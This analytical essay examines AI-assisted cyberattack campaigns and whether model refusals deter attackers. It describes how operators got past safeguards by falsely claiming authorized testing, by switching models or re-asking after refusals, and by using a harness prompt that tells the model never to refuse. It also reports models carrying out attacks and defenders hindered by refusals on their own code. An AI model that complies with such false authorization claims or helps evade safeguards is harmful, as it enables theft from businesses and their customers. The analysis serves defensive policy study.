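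These cases show that people can get past American safeguards, but counting them doesn't show whether American or Chinese safeguards are weaker. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) follows three reports that the company published in 2025, and each adds to the public record of Claude's misuse. If Lee is right that Chinese companies don't publish such reports, equivalent cases on their services become public only when an attacker leaves a server open. Some attacks can't be attributed to either country's models. Lee describes a July attack on the Taiwanese government in which the attacker got past a model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorized test. Dream, the security firm that investigated, couldn't identify the model.

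American open-weight models offer the most direct way to separate the effects of nationality and openness. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals from models made by Meta and Google, among others. In August 2025 the security firm ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write its malicious scripts. Researchers at New York University later said they had built it as an experiment, so PromptLock isn't evidence of criminal use. It does show that an American model will write malicious scripts when it runs outside its maker's control.

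If an attacker is willing to download a model and alter it, the maker's nationality makes little difference to refusals, and the maker's filters don't apply. Nationality matters more for hosted models, where the company can still choose which safeguards to use. Anthropic put blocking filters on its newer Opus models, while DeepSeek's service was still answering jailbroken requests in May. But other Chinese companies may not act as DeepSeek did, and an American company that hosted DeepSeek's models without filters would offer attackers much the same service.

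## How Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others responded

Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek seems to have commented publicly on the two campaigns. It is unclear whether Reuters asked them to, or whether either company closed an account over the attacks. Gambit and its partners worked to take down the attacker's servers, and Cairn's author posted a short statement. Moonshot announced limits on the hacking ability of a new Kimi model, although there is no good evidence that either operator used Kimi.

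### Anthropic

Anthropic did respond to Gambit's earlier investigation into the theft of Mexican government records. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that a spokesperson told Engadget that Anthropic had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned all the accounts involved. The spokesperson also said that Opus 4.6, Anthropic's latest model at the time, included tools to disrupt this kind of activity. The operator in the 2026 website breaches later used Opus 4.6.

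Those tools may still have flagged some of the operator's sessions, or Anthropic may have taken action that nobody outside the company knows about.

Anthropic hasn't announced a ban this time, possibly because the operator's account was with OpenRouter. Anthropic would have had to ask OpenRouter to close it, whereas in the Mexican case it had accounts it could close itself.

Anthropic published its September threat report before Gambit's report and covered cases only through August, so it isn't a response to the campaigns. Opus 5.5 came out on the day Gambit published, so the model's safeguards can't be a response either. Anthropic's later changes to its exemption program for security professionals could be, but nothing ties them to the breaches, and they wouldn't have affected an operator using Opus 4.6 through a router.

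### DeepSeek, Z.ai and OpenRouter

DeepSeek was probably in a better position than Anthropic to notice the Gambit campaign. Cairn's September attacks began on the day DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. Other companies usually take time to start hosting a new model, so many of Cairn's requests probably went to DeepSeek's own servers. V4 Pro had been out for months, so the Strix requests for it could have gone to any of several hosts.

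DeepSeek's silence is only weak evidence for Lee's claim that Chinese AI companies don't report criminal use of their models, because Anthropic, which does publish such reports, has apparently said nothing about these attacks either.

It is unclear whether Z.ai or OpenRouter has commented or closed any accounts. According to spending records, the operator bought models through OpenRouter for about seven weeks, so if OpenRouter closed an account in that time, the operator must have replaced it quickly.

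### What the router, the host and the maker can see

A request from the operator's server passed through at least two companies. OpenRouter charged the account, picked a host and forwarded the text. The host ran the model and sent the answer back through OpenRouter. The harness then carried out the model's instructions from the operator's machines. The AI companies could therefore read about the attack in the requests, but the traffic to the victim's website never passed through their systems.

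| Party | What it can observe | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Router | The text of every request, the account and its payments, and each model the customer tries | Single requests, particular models, or the whole account |
| Host | The text of requests that reach its machines, and possibly a label for the router's customer | Requests and answers on its machines |
| Maker that hosts its own model | The same as any host | The same, and it can withdraw the model from its own service |
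| Maker of an open-weight model that somebody else hosts | Nothing | Nothing, apart from what the model's training leads it to refuse |
| Author of an open-source harness | Nothing, unless the software reports back | Nothing in copies that people already have |

The table shows what each party could do given how the requests travel, but a router or host may promise not to store its customers' text. It could then scan requests as they pass, but not search them after a security firm publishes a report.

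OpenRouter had the fullest view of the Gambit campaign. If the operator also tried the newer models through OpenRouter, only OpenRouter could see the same customer receive refusals from those models, choose Opus 4.6, and run hundreds of hours of scans on GLM and DeepSeek models. Anthropic could see at most the requests to Claude, many of which looked like ordinary security testing.

Looking at activity across a whole account also helps with false claims of permission, which a model can't check. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a separate Cairn campaign that Unit 42 investigated. Chinese-speaking attackers, whom Unit 42 suspects of gathering intelligence for China, ran 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September. Thirteen operations used GLM 5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used DeepSeek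 V4 Pro. The attackers told the models that every job was authorized, and neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused.

Any one of those jobs could have been an authorized security test. But the targets included a teachers' union, a semiconductor company and an industry standards body, and the attackers tried to break into all 19 organizations within two weeks. A host or router that received all the requests from one customer could have asked for proof of permission. Such checks would also have inconvenienced some honest security firms, which also have many clients and run long scans. If the attackers had split their requests among several accounts, or run the models on their own machines, no company could have connected all the requests.

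If Claude Code ran on a DeepSeek model in the NorForge campaign, Anthropic may have seen none of the activity except any prompts that DeepSeek passed on to Claude. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek sometimes did this.

### Whether a ban reaches the person

Gambit's operator kept the harnesses, attack skills and records of past sessions on a separate server, so a ban from OpenRouter would not have removed them. The operator would have lost little more than the account's remaining balance and the time needed to open another. A ban would also have interrupted any attacks in progress, which often took hours.

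A ban by OpenRouter could have cut off access to all four models at once, whereas a ban by Anthropic could have cut off access only to Claude. To block one of a router's customers without cutting off the rest, a host needs the router to identify that customer.

Anthropic's dispute with the Chinese AI labs suggests that determined customers are hard to keep out. If the accusation that The Hacker News reported is true, Anthropic couldn't reliably exclude even companies it knew by name. A lone criminal has less money and fewer staff to get around Anthropic's controls, but also needs far fewer accounts.

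### Taking down the servers

Gambit contacted many of the affected companies and tried to have the attacker's servers shut down. Sela thanks the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks compromised machines, and other partners for their help. The acknowledgment doesn't name an AI company, though its "industry partners" could include one. InternetUA says Gambit also worked with Cloudflare, which reported that the attacker kept creating new servers.

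Constantin reports that Gambit confirmed skimmers at 19 named victims, compared with five in Sela's opening summary, and found them on more than 100 other websites. Blocking the server that receives the stolen card details makes a skimmer useless, but an attacker who still has access to the site can change the address the details are sent to. At one US wine retailer, a scheduled task put the skimmer back every two minutes after the company redeployed its site. Telling the victims was therefore probably more useful in the long run than removing servers.

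NorForge kept the addresses of the Cairn panels secret until somebody could take the panels down, because the panels exposed victims' passwords and weaknesses. Snorre says the Chinese-language group seemed to prefer one hosting network, Cgi Global Limited. Cgi Global could presumably have removed many of the 14 panels, but new ones kept appearing during the investigation.

The tools also remain available after servers are removed. Two months after Gambit's report, the operator in SOCRadar's case ran Strix against 26 payment and affiliate providers, according to ThreatRoundup.

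### Cairn's author

Cairn's author, who goes by le1xia0 online, acknowledged a message from Reuters but didn't immediately answer its questions. In a post on X quoted in Claims Journal's reprint, the author called Cairn "an innovative type of multi-agent architecture" that "was not designed for hacking attacks". The author wrote that if people use it for harmful attacks, "that is not my intention".

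Snorre's view that Cairn is a general problem-solving engine supports this. But Zorz reports that Cairn's default prompts include an instruction never to refuse a task. The instruction could have an innocent purpose, since an agent that stops partway through wastes a long run. It also makes the model less likely to refuse, by default, for everyone who uses Cairn.

Cairn's author could remove the instruction from the public version, but that wouldn't change the copies people already have. The attackers in Zorz's account ran a customized copy with attack skills that the public project lacks, and could easily have put the instruction back. The author could also make Cairn require a password by default. That would protect the clients of honest testers, but a password requirement might have hidden the NorForge campaign from Fagerland.

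### Moonshot's limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 24 October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it calls its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error) but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November and said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

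Moonshot used its own benchmark of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to measure the effect of removing the data. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, and a similar version without the measures scored 90.5 percent.

The score fell by about a tenth. If breaches in the NorForge campaign fell by the same proportion, the operator would have broken into about 90 companies instead of 100. The drop would hinder an attacker more if many steps had to succeed in a row. With ten steps and no retries, a 90.5 percent chance of success at each step gives a 37 percent chance overall, while an 81 percent chance gives 12 percent. The real effect would be smaller than this because Cairn lets agents retry for hours.

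K3.1 Pro also outperformed its predecessor on the benchmark. Removing the data made the improvement smaller, but an attacker who switched from the older model would still gain hacking ability. It is unclear whether Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro from scratch or built it from an existing model. If it used an existing model, the filtering would also not have removed what that model had already learned.

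Moonshot could release an open-weight model much better at hacking than Kimi K3 and still keep to its stated aim, because the "absolute frontier" presumably includes closed American models, which scored far above Kimi K3 in the UK and US tests in July. Anyone can run an open-weight model without filters, so comparing it with other open-weight models would be a better way to judge the added risk.

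Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping more organizations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. This is reasonable, but it also means that removing the data has a drawback, because defending software involves finding vulnerabilities and the filtered model is presumably worse at that too.

People could download K3.1 Pro's weights by early December. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), ranks it as the best downloadable model, about three months behind the best public closed models. That comparison covers general ability, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Moonshot has tested the model's hacking ability since its release.

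### Whether the breaches prompted Moonshot's announcement

The announcement came five days after the Reuters story, but nothing on record links the two. Moonshot had to remove the data before the relevant training and also produce and test the comparison version, which it could hardly have done in five days with a model of that size. Reuters also named DeepSeek and Claude Code rather than Kimi, and AsiaOne's account of the announcement mentions neither campaign.

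News coverage could have affected the announcement's timing or wording, but other stories from the same week are at least as likely to have done so. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* names Moonshot among the companies whose models a group called CyberCartel used against more than 400 Latin American financial targets. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarizes a WIRED story about four more groups, which attacked health care, government and other organizations between May and August.

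The UK and US tests are a more plausible influence on the training itself. In July, the two governments' testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from carrying out attacks, which gave Moonshot three months to respond. This is only an inference from the dates, and Moonshot may have started earlier for its own reasons.

### China's draft export controls

China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before Moonshot's announcement, so probably before NorForge's report. According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. It cites the risk of people using such tools to get past security protections or attack critical infrastructure, the defense industry and core government systems. The draft was still open for public comment on 24 October.

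The controls might have done little to stop either operator. Nobody has established where the operators were. The controls limit what leaves China, so an operator inside China could have kept using Chinese models and tools. An operator abroad could have bought DeepSeek or GLM as general-purpose models, and it is unclear whether rules about malware and vulnerability discovery would cover those. The rules may apply more clearly to Cairn, but people around the world already have copies of it.

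The draft rules could matter more to companies like Moonshot, because publishing a model's weights makes them available in every country at once. If the final rules classified models that are good at finding vulnerabilities as restricted tools, Moonshot would have a legal reason to limit that ability before release.

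## Whether a refusal stops an attacker or sends them to another model

Moonshot's training limits and Anthropic's refusals do little good if an attacker can simply use some other model. This objection to safeguards is the displacement argument, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can switch to another model.
2. Switching costs very little.
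3. The other model is good enough for the attack.
4. Safeguards on the newest models therefore prevent little harm.

*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June 2026 security newsletter from Risky Business, argues that nobody can now restrict AI's powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users, and points to freely available open-weight models. It agrees on this lack of control with the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

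The conclusion follows only if "good enough" means about as good as the model that refused. Suppose an attacker breaks into 50 companies using a weaker substitute, but would have broken into 80 with the model that refused. The refusal has then protected 30 companies. So safeguards could prevent a lot of harm even if attackers switch models easily.

### How easily the operator could switch

Switching models was very easy in the Gambit campaign because the operator reached every model through one OpenRouter account, and the older Opus model cost the same as the newer ones. Models that would comply were also easy to find. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM 5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that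 DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused the institute's tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

The only documented case of the attacker changing models after a refusal is in Hermes, from newer models to Opus 4.6, so the cheap Chinese models in Strix and Cairn may not have been replacements for models that refused. The newer models were probably also Anthropic's. If so, the attacker only switched between Anthropic models, and Anthropic could have blocked the switch itself. That would make the case better evidence of a gap in Anthropic's safeguards than of open-weight models making safeguards pointless.

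### Whether a cheaper model was good enough

Cheap models were good enough to break into online shops. Sanabria (2026) points out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers rarely need difficult techniques, because flaws that are years old still give them plenty of ways in.

The agents could also manage harder jobs. In one NorForge case that Claims Journal describes, they found no weakness in a big company's public application, so they searched digital records for related systems. This led them to a control panel, which they reported getting into after hours of trial and error. Fagerland said this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond an amateur with borrowed tools. It is unclear which model did it.

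The substitutes fall further behind on longer attacks. AISI found that GLM 5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in a long attack on a simulated company network. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 in the long attack. A full-length run with V4 Pro cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for either Opus model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help when success is partly luck, but much less when the model always gets stuck at the same step.

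The operator's choice of model for steering the campaign is evidence against the argument that an attacker refused help with that task would simply switch to another model. The operator paid far more to run Hermes on Opus 4.6 than a Chinese model would have cost, probably because the Chinese models seemed worse at this work.

Habit alone is a less likely reason for keeping an expensive model in one harness, because the same person switched another harness, Strix, from GLM to DeepSeek within weeks.

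The design of the harness could also explain the choice. If Claude wrote or revised many of the skills in Hermes, they would probably suit Claude better than DeepSeek, and changing the model could have made the setup less reliable. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes the general point that the risk increasingly comes from the full system of model, harness, tools and autonomy rather than from the model alone. If this is why the operator stayed with Claude, switching would have taken more work than picking another model from a router's menu, but only a few weeks of rewriting skills.

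Gambit's logs might help to separate these explanations. If they contain Hermes sessions in which the operator tried a DeepSeek model and then went back to Claude, habit is an unlikely explanation. Testers could separate ability from harness design by giving both models the same steering tasks in a fresh copy of Hermes with no accumulated skills.

### What the newer models would have added

The refusals prevented whatever harm the operator would have done with a newer model but didn't do with Opus 4.6. That harm is hard to estimate because Sela doesn't say which requests the newer models refused.

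The operator would probably have used a newer Claude model in Hermes rather than in Cairn. At $62.50 for a run of 1,000 calls, the 105 September projects would have cost about $6,600 on an Opus model, compared with $110 to $220 on V4.1 Flash. The operator was making enough money to afford this, but those six days would have used up more than a third of the estimated spending for seven weeks.

In Hermes, a better model would have mattered mostly after a break-in. The operator got into dozens of companies. Gambit could account for stolen card records from only two of them, though it found skimmers on the websites of others. A more capable model might have turned more of that access into stolen cards, or needed fewer corrections from the operator. But many of the companies may have had no card data within reach, in which case no model would have helped.

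The logs could show what happened after each refusal. The refusal only delayed the attack by a few minutes if the operator sent the same request to Opus 4.6 and it completed the task, but it prevented a theft if the operator gave up on that company. A controlled comparison would be more informative. Anthropic could rebuild some of the tasks on test websites and run them with a newer model whose safeguards are off, with Opus 4.6 and with V4.1 Flash, all in the same harness and on the same budget. The number of sites each model breached, and the number of human prompts it needed, would measure how much more the operator could have done if the newer model had not refused.

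### The attackers nobody sees

Gambit and NorForge could report only on attackers who had found a model that worked. Someone who asked Claude for help breaking into a shop, was refused and gave up would have left no server of stolen data, Cairn panel or victims. This selection effect makes refusals look less effective than they are.

Suppose that 200 would-be attackers meet a refusal, and that investigators find one in twenty of those who switch to another model. Investigators would find one attacker if 180 give up and 20 switch, and nine if 20 give up and 180 switch. Every attacker they find has switched in both situations, so the reports would support the displacement argument equally well whether refusals stopped most people or hardly anyone. The number of cases would distinguish the two situations only if somebody knew how many people had tried.

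The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because Fagerland could find only attackers who had left their Cairn panels exposed. More careful attackers, including any who run open-weight models on their own machines, are largely missing, and they probably find it easier than most to replace a model that refuses.

The panels record some failed attacks, since most of the sites in the NorForge campaign were not breached. But the people behind those attacks already had a model that complied, so the failures don't help to count the people who gave up before finding one.

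AI companies have better data on whether attackers switch models after a refusal. OpenRouter could take every account that had a hacking request refused in a given month and count how many sent a similar request to another model within a week. The count would include honest security testers and miss people who moved to a different service, but it would still be much better evidence than a handful of exposed servers.

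### Delay, added cost and detection

A refusal can be useful even if it only delays the attacker. A single refusal barely delays somebody using a router, but an attacker who needs the abilities of the newest models may have to wait months until a model without effective safeguards catches up. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

In April 2026, Anthropic used such a wait deliberately by giving trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published. Finding flaws early helps companies that install fixes promptly. If Sanabria is right that attackers mostly exploit flaws that are years old, a few extra months would have done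 little to protect many of the shops in these campaigns.

A refusal that sends an attacker to a weaker model matters mainly because it can reduce the number of victims. If a refusal had forced the NorForge operator to use a model that succeeded half as often, the same list of targets would have produced about 50 victims instead of 100. Each breach would have cost about $100 instead of $50, which is still trivial for a criminal.

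The effect on detection is less clear. A refusal can alert the provider, which may then review the rest of the account and ban the customer. But it also gives the attacker a reason to go elsewhere, possibly to a company that won't report the misuse. Lee makes that complaint about the makers of Chinese models. An American company that refuses may lose sight of an attacker who carries on. That is a reason for the company to quickly share what it learned with routers, other hosts and likely victims, though not a good reason to keep helping the attacker.

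### How long a safeguard might hold

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI based the estimate on an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test how well a model can turn a weakness into a working attack.

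On this estimate, a safeguard on a leading model could keep its hacking abilities from attackers for six or seven months. Fable 5.1 seems to have come out on 1 September 2026. If nobody got past its safeguards, attackers would have to wait until March or early April 2027 for an open-weight model as good at hacking.

Other estimates of the lag range from about three to seven months.

| Estimate | Lag | What it compares |
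|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months | About fifteen hacking benchmarks |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 months | GLM 5.2 on short hacking tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | Just under 7 months | GLM 5.2 on simulated networks |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 291 hacking tasks |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder. Raschka's estimate is the shortest, but it doesn't measure hacking specifically, and Moonshot deliberately held back hacking ability in K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows a similar difference in its own estimates, with a four-month lag in general ability in May.

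The estimated delay also depends on which date is used for GLM 5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare it with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", counting back from late October. That range includes early April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But GLM 5.3 was available well before October. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, people could download a model that Fasano and colleagues compare to Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it. Attackers care about when a substitute first appears, so the shorter figure is probably the better guide. On that basis, an equivalent of Fable 5.1 would be available in late January.

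All these dates assume that the safeguard works for the whole period. It may not, since a jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension within days of its release. The dates also assume that no company sells an equally capable closed model with weaker safeguards, and that older models aren't capable enough. The last assumption was wrong in the Gambit campaign, where Opus 4.6 was good enough to keep the thefts going.

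AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened by the middle of 2026. It could grow again if other makers of open-weight models copy Moonshot and remove hacking data, or if they stop publishing the weights of their best models.

The estimates also don't account for attackers spending more on a weaker model. Lyptus measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can handle, based on how long a human would need. The Decoder reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when testers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. Horizons have been doubling every 5.7 months, so that increase equals about ten months of progress, more than the whole lag. Open-weight models are cheap enough that an attacker could easily afford five times the tokens.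 But the extra tokens may help a weaker model less. In the AISI test, GLM 5.2 stalled partway through the network attack even though each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

If the models that refused the Gambit operator were Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8, their lead in hacking ability had probably ended before the September attacks. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.8 in CAISI's tests, and GLM 5.3 seems close to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM 5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple methods, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's earlier model also readily helped build attacks in other tests. The operator could presumably have used GLM 5.3, yet Gambit doesn't list it. The operator may not have got around to trying it, or may have wanted Claude for something that hacking benchmarks don't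 measure.

There is also disagreement about what happens when a safeguard's head start runs out. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM 5.3 fixes that the maker of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000, the model built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. An attacker would still have to get people to visit that page.

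Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued a few weeks earlier that even publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a disaster. If so, the months of delay that safeguards provide are worth less than their supporters think. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, which some called "Black October", made Lambert nervous about that view but did not largely change it. It is too early to tell who is right, because GLM 5.3 has been available for only about two months.

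### What refusals cost defenders

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers and run into the same refusals. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent his team had released the week before. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped possible attacks on the software but refused to go beyond a certain point. In Claude Code, Fable 5's safeguards flagged the request, and the tool proposed continuing with a less capable model. The team switched to Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 and finished the review.

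Ng sees no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code, and says that several security officers have complained of similar refusals. Ng also mentions in the letter that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, turned to GLM 5.2 when closed models failed to help it respond to an accidental attack by an OpenAI system. Ng is a committed supporter of open-weight models and was promoting OpenWorker, but the complaint is plausible because a filter can't easily determine who owns the code.

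The standard reply is that AI companies can give verified defenders fuller access to their models, as Anthropic has done through Glasswing and its exemption program. Ng doesn't mention applying to either company for an exemption. A wait of two days, or even two weeks, is inconvenient for a planned review but not a serious obstacle.

This complaint is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the displacement argument. If open-weight models are nearly as good as the ones that refuse, defenders can switch to them too, and a refusal hinders them little more than it hinders an attacker. If open-weight models are much worse, refusals do hurt defenders, but they also deprive attackers of a much better model. Critics of refusals can answer that defenders are less free to switch than attackers. A bank's rules may forbid it from sending its code to a Chinese company's servers, and few small firms have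 the hardware to run a model like K3 themselves, while a criminal can use any model that works.

This makes the speed and reach of the exemption programs very important. Large companies can get approval before an attack begins. A small open-source project may not know it needs approval until a model refuses during a review, and a company under attack can't wait two weeks for an answer.
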